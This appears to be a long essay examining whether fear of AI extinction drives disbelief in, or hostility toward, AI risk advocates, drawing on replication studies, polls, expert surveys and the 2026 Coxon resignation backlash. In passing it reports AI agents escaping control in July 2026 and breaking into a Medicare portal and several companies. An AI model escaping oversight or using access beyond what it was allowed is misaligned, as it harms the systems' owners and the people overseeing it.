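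But the theory also applies to people who don't find the warning credible or haven't heard one. It predicts that a person who has just come from a funeral will be harsher to an AI risk advocate. Advocates themselves presumably think about death more than most people do, and many have built their lives around preventing extinction, so the theory predicts that they will be hostile to critics who call their cause nonsense. It doesn't always predict hostility, though. *Destined to die but not to wage war* (2013), a review of research on the theory, argues that thoughts of death can reduce conflict as well as increase it.

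### What the replications left standing

In another experiment, published by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues in 1994, Americans imagined either their own death or watching television. They then rated two authors, one who had praised the United States and one who had criticized it. Those who had imagined dying preferred the patriotic author by a wider margin. The experiment is especially relevant to AI risk advocates because it measured how people judge someone who says something unwelcome.

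In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure designed with advice from the original researchers, and others designed their own. Neither group reproduced the effect. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original finding was a false positive, or that it depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist.

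The final report put the average effect at 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, according to *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues had reported an average of 0.82 for the published research on the theory.

Supporters of the theory disputed the result. Armand Chatard and colleagues argued that Klein and colleagues had departed from their own plan, which Chatard's group read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition. When Chatard's group left out the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 ways of choosing which participants and laboratories to count. Some of these included only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with the United States, because the original researchers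 expected the effect to be clearest among them. Most of the analyses still gave evidence against the effect.

Other tests of patriotism have had the same outcome. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports one experiment with 101 people in Norway and another with 784 in the United States. Small studies of a weak effect should sometimes come out in the wrong direction by chance, but hardly any in the older literature do, according to Replication Index, a blog that checks the credibility of psychological research. This suggests that many disappointing results were never published.

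A more basic part of the theory did replicate. In a *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found that a reminder of death brings further thoughts of death to mind. The effect was stronger immediately than after a delay, which fits poorly with the usual version of the theory, in which people suppress such thoughts at first and the thoughts return later.

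Researchers are still trying to salvage the rest of the work on reminders of death. One proposal is that thoughts of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds, which would make them harsher in some settings and kinder in others. Schindler, Hildard and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for this in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and called for large, preregistered experiments and more specific theories before anyone relies on it.

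None of these replications repeated the hot sauce experiment, so its finding about aggression could still be true. However, it came from the same research tradition and relies on the same mechanism, so it deserves much less weight now than it did in 1998. An AI warning surely makes some people think about death, but there is no longer good evidence that this makes them turn on the person who gave the warning.

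Research on fear appeals also tests the theory, because 89 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death. They found no support for the theory's predictions about when such messages would work better or worse. But in 18 samples, a message mentioned death and asked people to give up something they took pride in, such as fast driving. The average effect in these samples was −0.11, compared with 0.48 in the six samples where a similar message did not mention death. Both figures are too uncertain to show a real difference. If the difference is real, it would apply more to engineers who are proud of building AI than to the general public.

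### Dire warnings about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because one person can do little about it and the worst forecasts concern everyone. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) tested whether dire forecasts increase doubt by contradicting the belief that the world is just. In their first study, 97 students read an article on global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the dire ending. In the second, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world was either just or unjust, then watched frightening climate videos. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

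These studies are among the few experiments in which a more alarming forecast made some people doubt the danger. They measured disbelief and inaction, but not what participants thought of the scientists. Human extinction would kill the innocent along with the guilty, so a belief in a just world could also make people resist warnings about AI. However, the samples were very small, especially in the second study. The first study also compared a bleak ending with a hopeful one, so its result may show that solutions reassured people, not that the bleak ending made them doubt.

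A much larger experiment found little sign of this backlash. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message intended to provoke negative emotions. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that earned real donations for planting trees.

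The gloomy message increased information sharing the most, by about 12%. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief the most, but only by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. None of the 11 interventions increased the effort people put into planting trees, and several reduced it.

People would be unlikely to spread a message that produced widespread denial. But the results also show why researchers should measure disbelief and inaction separately, since an intervention that makes people believe or share more may still not get them to do any work. The interventions mostly affected people who weren't already climate sceptics, so an advocate who judges a frightening speech by how many people repost it might be counting those who already agreed.

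### Warnings about AI

The largest of the early experiments on AI warnings does not show a backlash. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to harms it was already causing, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

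This is what research on fear appeals would predict, and the opposite of what would happen if dread usually produced disbelief. But a few headlines are a mild warning, and readers were not asked to picture the disaster in their own lives, as Meindertsma's participants were. Readers can also feel more concerned about a catastrophe while still thinking it very unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems, so they asked about the risks rather than the people who warn of them. It is hard to find experiments in which participants read an AI warning and then rate its author. Without them, nobody knows whether advocates who frighten an audience lose its goodwill, keep it or gain respect for speaking plainly.

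Even an experiment with such ratings could miss much of what advocates complain about. Suppose a frightening warning persuades most listeners but makes one in a hundred furious. The speaker's average rating might well rise. But if a million people heard the warning, 10,000 would be furious, and they would be far more likely than the others to write to the speaker.

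## Surveys of what people believe and fear about AI

In the United States, where most of the recent polls were done, between a quarter and a half of people call an AI catastrophe likely, and nearly three-quarters say the possibility concerns them. This rules out the idea that dread usually makes people refuse to believe in a catastrophe, because if it did, few would say they expected one. A minority could still be in denial, but ordinary polls can't identify them, because people who have talked themselves out of a fear give the same answers as people who never had it.

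### How many Americans expect the worst

Pollsters have asked about the end of humanity in several ways. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll by the magazine *The Argument*. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a Public First survey for Politico, taken within a week of Coxon's resignation. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is the most recent of the four.

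| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| *The Argument* | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | September 13 to 15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
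| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The lower of the first two figures is half the other and more recent, so growing alarm can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from polling voters instead of all adults. Some people may also count the ruin of civilization as destroying humanity, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

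The difference between "could" and "will" matters too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates it with a die. Suppose one side has a star and three others might have one. It's reasonable to answer 1/6 when asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. A person can likewise be concerned that AI could threaten human survival and still think it probably won't. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore includes many people who merely don't rule it out, and *The Argument*'s 27% is a better guide to how many expect it.

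The explanation from fear requires only a minority of deniers, so it could be right although even 27% is a lot of people to believe something supposedly too painful to believe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were not concerned at all. That 11% alone would be tens of millions of adults, and a few thousand of them could produce all the abuse that AI risk advocates receive.

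### Whether people want AI to slow down

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% held this view, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll preferred safety to staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

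Support for a complete stop depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, and 31% wanted it to continue. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

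Solution aversion can't cause much disbelief among people who like the remedy, and these answers suggest that most of the public likes this one, at least in its milder form. Solution aversion is more likely to matter among people who build AI, invest in it or think the United States must stay ahead of China.

Another reason critics of AI risk advocates often give for their anger is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. This belief can make them angry even if it is mistaken, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest it is. In those experiments, headlines about catastrophe left people just as concerned about present harms. The Quinnipiac poll also fits poorly with a distraction effect. Even after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous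 AI agents.

### Believing without much fear

Many people who expect a catastrophe seem to carry on much as before. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of the two issues most important to them. While 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI among their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting extinction evidently made little difference to how voters ranked AI.

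Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, which is close to Wiggins's view that extinction from AI provokes too little feeling. But a list of only two issues can understate people's concern. They may worry a good deal about the issue they would rank third, or leave an issue off because they doubt any politician will deal with it.

Some may just feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, worries most about losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe people out, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." On Bénabou's model, someone who feels unable to control a danger has a strong reason to deny it. Theusch doesn't seem to deny it or to feel much dread. One interview proves little, but if this attitude is common, people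 can protect their peace of mind without rejecting the warning or resenting the person who gives it.

Surveys about emotions find a lot of worry, but the worry is about AI in general. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which half said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it every day. If enjoying a technology gave people a strong motive to dismiss its dangers, daily users should worry much less than others. Daily users may still have dismissed the risk of extinction, since people can worry about AI for other reasons, such as cheating in schools.

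In the same survey, the share of people who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Most of that anger is presumably directed at the technology or the companies that make it, so the result is not evidence that people are angry at those who warn about AI.

### Politics and distrust

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might wipe out humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Fear of extinction should affect both groups in roughly the same way, and both saw the same AI progress, so it is hard to see why dread would have kept only conservatives from becoming more worried.

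Party loyalty is a more likely explanation. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed slowing AI down. About three-quarters of Democrats told the pollsters in late September that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But politics doesn't explain everything, because 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris.

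In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. This is one of the accusations that PauseAI attributes to fear and denial.

A simpler explanation for most of this suspicion is that people who expect executives to lie for money will also suspect them of it when they talk about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Because 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% of all respondents must have had that concern and also distrusted the leaders. The question was about company leaders, so it doesn't measure how many people are as suspicious of a campaigner or an academic with nothing to sell.

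Even if surveys found that people who don't believe AI is dangerous are more likely to call the warnings marketing, the finding would be hard to interpret. People who are sure there is no danger need another explanation for an executive's warnings, and marketing is the obvious one. They would give this explanation whether they disbelieved out of fear or after careful reading.

### What divides the experts

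AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, and some depend on it for a living. As a group, they don't refuse to believe in the danger either. The 2024 survey that Alexander describes showed this, and so did a larger one by the research group AI Impacts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, reports that roughly 40% of the AI Impacts respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

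Field's survey examined what people who doubt warnings of AI catastrophe and people who worry about it disagree on. Answers tended to fall into two groups. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which could be switched off if it misbehaved. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety, but not by much. For example, the survey covered "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Knowing about this idea had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

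Experts' wishes were more closely related to their beliefs. Asked on a five-point scale whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, those who wanted human-level AI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Field defined human-level AI as systems better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would sensible planning, because someone who thinks AI is easy to switch off has less reason to delay it. If wishful thinking is responsible, the wish could just as well be for what AI might achieve, or for a career in building it, as for an escape from dread.

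Field's results count slightly against an implication of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, that the least powerful people are the most likely to be in denial. Experts in industry, who have more influence over AI than most academics, agreed most strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks. Their average agreement was 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and only about 10 worked in AI safety. Only one in ten of the experts Field emailed replied, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

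Partway through the survey, each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. The passages included a vivid scenario of the near future and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Field saw a slight shift towards concern overall, too small to be statistically reliable, and suggests that the experts may have been defensive. They may also have thought about the subject for years and found nothing new in a few paragraphs. One bluntly criticised a passage's argument, objecting that it contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

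### Sceptics who studied the arguments

Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why people still disagree after months of study. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict world events, ran a tournament in which AI experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than skilled general forecasters did. Neither side persuaded the other. Alexander suggested that many participants were largely new to the arguments and had too little time to absorb them.

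The institute tested this suggestion in a second study in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for things that could happen before 2030 that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

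Neither group changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (including extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

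Each side could summarize the other's case well, so Rosenberg and colleagues think that misunderstanding and lack of effort are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The sides also agreed about much of the future, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected something similar to happen to humans once AI became much more intelligent than them.

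This is better evidence about familiarity than Field's survey, because it followed the same people while they learned the arguments. But it included only 22 people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. People with no settled view might have changed their views more.

The sceptics didn't behave like people avoiding a painful subject, though nobody measured their distress. They spent more than twice as long on it as the worried participants did. Several said their own low estimates were still alarming, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, such as the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being, the sceptics put the total risk at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

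The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. An advocate of the explanation from fear could argue that a disaster several centuries away is much easier to live with, so a person who wanted comfort but could not deny the whole argument might postpone the disaster beyond the lifetime of anyone they knew. However, people who think the world changes slowly would also give a late date, and the sceptics could explain why they thought so.

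Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motivated reasoning played a part. The sceptics said they found theory unconvincing but would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities seriously, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was at least a step towards such a demonstration. Asking the same forecasters for new estimates would be a fairly easy test. If their estimates hadn't risen, and they had no good reason to treat the incident differently from the evidence they once asked for, the case for motivated reasoning would be stronger, though the result wouldn't show that fear was the motive.

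### Why fear is hard to find in a survey

A survey might find that people who are more frightened of AI also think extinction is more likely. This would not rule out the motivated-reasoning explanation, because the result would be the same if fear caused a great deal of disbelief in the risk.

Suppose two towns of 100 people hear the same warning. In the first, 60 people find it convincing and become frightened, while the other 40 find it silly and stay calm. In the second, 80 people are convinced and frightened at first, but 20 of them can't bear the fear and calm down by persuading themselves that the warning is nonsense. A poll a month later would find 60 frightened believers and 40 calm disbelievers in each town. It would show a perfect link between fear and belief in both, but not that half of the disbelievers in the second town, and none in the first, are in denial.

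If denial works, it removes the fear that caused it, so a survey may find no fear in people who are in denial. Finding people who are both frightened and disbelieving wouldn't show whether fear caused their disbelief either. Their denial might be incomplete, or they might think the chance of extinction is 1% and reasonably be frightened of that.

To tell the two towns apart, a researcher would have to interview the same people several times, starting before they had given AI much thought. In the second town, 20 people would first become more frightened and more convinced, and then lose both the fear and the belief. Most polls question different people each time, so they can't detect this. In the Quinnipiac polls, for example, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026. That could mean few people changed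 their minds, or that many did in opposite directions.

People can also stop believing a warning because they have found a good argument against it. So the researcher would need to ask people, at the first interview, how distressing they would find it to become convinced that AI was likely to kill everyone. If dread causes denial, those who expected the most distress should later be the most likely to abandon the belief, even among people who had seen the same evidence and arguments.

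The researcher could also see what people choose to read by offering them a short article with the best case for worrying about AI, a reassuring article by an equally qualified writer, and one about something else. People in denial should avoid the first and welcome the second, while people who find the subject boring should be happy to skip both. A confident sceptic who likes an argument might even choose the alarming one. The sceptical forecasters seem more like this last group because they spent 80 hours on the subject, although they had signed up for a study that required it.

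All of this would test only whether dread produces disbelief. To test whether it also produces hostility, the survey would have to ask about a particular AI risk advocate, with separate questions about whether the argument was sound and whether the person was honest, sane and well-meaning. It would also have to record people's politics, their trust in technology companies and whether they earn a living from AI, since each of these could cause hostility without fear of extinction. If dread does produce hostility, people who had become frightened and then talked themselves out of it should be harsher about the advocate than people who had never believed the warning. If both groups were equally harsh, fear might explain why some of them disbelieved the warning, but not why they attacked the person who gave it.

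## The public record of attacks on AI risk advocates

Surveys can't show who attacks AI risk advocates, but many of the attacks are public. In the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, the attackers mostly said they distrusted AI companies, opposed regulation, or thought the warnings were false and harmful. Signs of dread are rare in these cases, and the clearest come from people who don't seem to have attacked anyone.

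### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and switched from training models to safety research a week before resigning. Coxon's persistent "feeling of impending doom" continued after the switch. Coxon left two months before some company equity was due to vest, and said the money had barely affected the decision.

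Coxon announced the resignation in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and writing that no other human activity was as dangerous. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon also thought people were underestimating what AI can do. In later interviews, Coxon called the race between the companies "an arrogant gamble".

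According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as when the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert tries to explain the difference. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says OpenAI's mathematical results and the hacking of Hugging Face had since dried it out. Coxon had also given the *Wall Street Journal* the story in advance and probably asked advocacy groups to spread it. Lambert considers this normal practice and doubts that anyone involved expected such a large audience.

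Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly sided with Coxon, as paddo notes, but then explained how the company would continue its work. That weekend, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, said they were leaving to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

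Monin and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who build AI would resent a colleague who quits on principle, but most of those who spoke up at Anthropic did the opposite. Anthropic describes itself as a company that cares about safety, so Coxon was appealing to values the staff already claimed to hold. Research on objectors in organizations suggests that such appeals can win approval. But anyone at Anthropic who resented Coxon's posts had good reason to keep quiet, because attacking a former colleague for caring too much about safety would have looked terrible.

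### Arguments, credentials and mockery

Outside the company, people replied to Coxon with arguments, doubts about credentials, mockery, and the charge that such warnings serve the AI industry. The same article often contained several of these.

Lambert made one of the more detailed arguments against Coxon's position. Coxon's fear depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people can no longer keep up. Lambert expects AI to speed up research, but thinks the systems still lack intuition and creativity, and that companies will need people to build models and decide how to use computing power. Each round of improvement would therefore yield less than Coxon fears. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but would like more debate about biological risks and AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

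Hamiel objects that people who predict extinction "never have any specifics" and simply assume that a superintelligence would work out how to do it. This is an overstatement, since *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write, describes an AI releasing a dozen biological weapons in major cities and hunting down the survivors with drones. A better objection is that describing a disaster in detail doesn't make it likely. Hamiel comes closer to this when discussing a report by the research organization RAND, whose researchers could not show that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, or rule it out. Hamiel thinks advocates inflate the tiny probability that such a result leaves open.

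Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, uses an AI incident to argue against people who warn of extinction. An OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal, and Korman argues that the real danger comes from mundane incidents like this one, which the companies make worse by fixating on a future "machine god". Critics like Korman report bad news about AI themselves, so they are not refusing to hear it.

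The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that "a junior researcher" set off the debate, and calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, notes that Coxon had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months, but leaves out Coxon's earlier work at OpenAI. Ball admits that nobody could call Geoffrey Hinton a foot soldier. Hinton won a Nobel prize for work on AI, and told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

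Ball's stronger objection is that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. Someone who has trained language models for three years has learned a lot about them, but much less about how a conflict between humans and machines would go. The objection also applies to Hinton, and to AI researchers who say that everything will be fine.

Most of the mockery came from Hamiel, who, besides the remark about the "AI psychosis factory", described the idea of extinction by AI as "a phoenix rising from a sewer". Lambert criticizes the companies' employees in a similar way but without the contempt, saying that many of them are out of touch and work with "a religious energy", and that living in that environment would distort anyone's judgement. Lambert doesn't blame most of them individually, insists that Coxon acted in good faith, and criticizes people who made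 a scapegoat of Coxon over personal details. Disbelief alone doesn't explain the insults, since both writers reject the forecast and think that life inside an AI company warps people's views, but they treat Coxon very differently.

### The charge that the warning serves the industry

Tenbarge, Ball and Hamiel all think that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Tenbarge calls it a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Hamiel summarizes the logic as "Powerful AI is profitable AI", and points out that the companies endorsed Coxon's warning, though one might have expected them to silence it. Ball thinks the industry has "groomed" the public for years with stories about brilliant men and their dangerous inventions, but that its leaders now seem to believe the stories themselves.

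Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, goes further and argues that the warnings conceal a reactionary political project. Wallens also asks why the companies don't simply shut their systems down if extinction is imminent, a good question that Coxon presumably wants answered too.

Alexander replies to the general charge in three ways. Experts with no ties to the companies are about as worried as those who work there. The executives were also worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Finally, Alexander argues that the plot would be an incredibly dumb way to make money. The first two points are strong evidence that the executives did not invent the danger to sell chatbots, but weaker evidence against Ball's version, because a sincere belief can also be good for business.

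The charge fits Coxon badly, since people who want to promote a company seldom resign from it and give up their shares. Most of these writers aim it at the companies and treat Coxon as someone who has come to believe the companies' story. The companies, unlike the innocent messengers in John and colleagues' experiments, have something to gain from appearing powerful, so suspicion of them needs no special psychological explanation.

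Advocates use the same sort of argument. Alexander mentions in passing that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Futrelle's article sets out the case for alarm, including break-ins by Anthropic's agents at four companies and by Meta's at one. Its headline calls the other side "AI risk deniers", a label that could cover even Lambert, who expects serious harm from AI but not extinction.

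The clearest sign of dread in the Coxon case comes from Tenbarge's readers. After sharing a sceptical thread about the resignation, Tenbarge received "a flood of messages from anxious folks" and from people who didn't understand why an industry would say it was working towards human extinction. Frightened people who write to a sceptic may well be hoping for reassurance, which fits the claim that fear pushes people towards disbelief. But Tenbarge doesn't describe any of them attacking Coxon.

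Tenbarge was angry partly because the warnings have "the effect of terrorizing the public". Fear can therefore produce hostility in someone who isn't afraid. A person who thinks an alarm is false may get angry on behalf of the people it frightened.

### Attacks from government and industry

On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon's posts, President Trump wrote on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster". He was dismissing the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", with robots marching into cities. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that Trump compared this idea to warnings about climate change, which he had also dismissed. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) describes the attack as starkly personal.

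David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, had already voiced this suspicion in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what the technology might become, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Tenbarge makes much the same accusation on a feminist news site that otherwise has little in common with the Trump administration.

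In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace the source of the attacks posted on X after Coxon's resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers have ties to it.) All nine lines of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

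Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. They included the advocacy groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype.

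This is good evidence that organized interests amplified the attacks. If a group exists to oppose AI regulation, that is enough to explain why it attacks people who want it. The analysis is weaker evidence about hostility in general. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so the results show who promoted them most on one website, not why an ordinary reader might join in. One of the nine lines of attack, that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary, is an argument about policy. Johnston, who sympathizes with the advocates, also acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the advocates' message.

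### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Pinker and Alexander both admire reasoned argument, but their dispute ended up involving each other's honour. Pinker was sceptical about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who worry about it of a "bad epistemic habit" of starting with a couple of assumptions and building a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. He also said that parts of the effective altruism movement had "jumped the shark" by moving from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

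On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, writing, "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous." Another post accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker declined six days later, saying that formal debates reward clever put-downs and do little to show who is right. In his letter, he apologized for any unintended offence and called Alexander's integrity "inspiring", but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. He also said that attacking an idea is not attacking a person, and denied ever calling Alexander names like "paranoid". That denial is narrower than the complaint, which was about how Pinker treated a whole group of people, partly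 by sharing what others had said about them.

The first of the four arguments in Pinker's letter is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Pinker argues that the doom scenarios instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine, and so ignore the limits a superintelligence would have.

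Alexander answered on October 6 that the case for worry needs only a common-sense idea of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. Alexander added that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together in people, in other animals and across generations of AI models. For example, the AI systems best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

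This answers the objection that intelligence is too vague to compare. It is a weaker answer to the point about experiments, because a machine could be far better than people at every mental task and still have to wait for test results. Pinker's poor record of predicting AI progress is a reason to trust his forecasts less, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would kill anyone.

The same letter contained the remarks about dishonour, and Alexander admitted it would be "viscerally satisfying" to read Pinker's words aloud on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used the line as a heading. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on November 23, opens by quoting the passage about mass murder in *AI 2027*. It then notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that 2027 was about six weeks away.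 The forecast's writers had called 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

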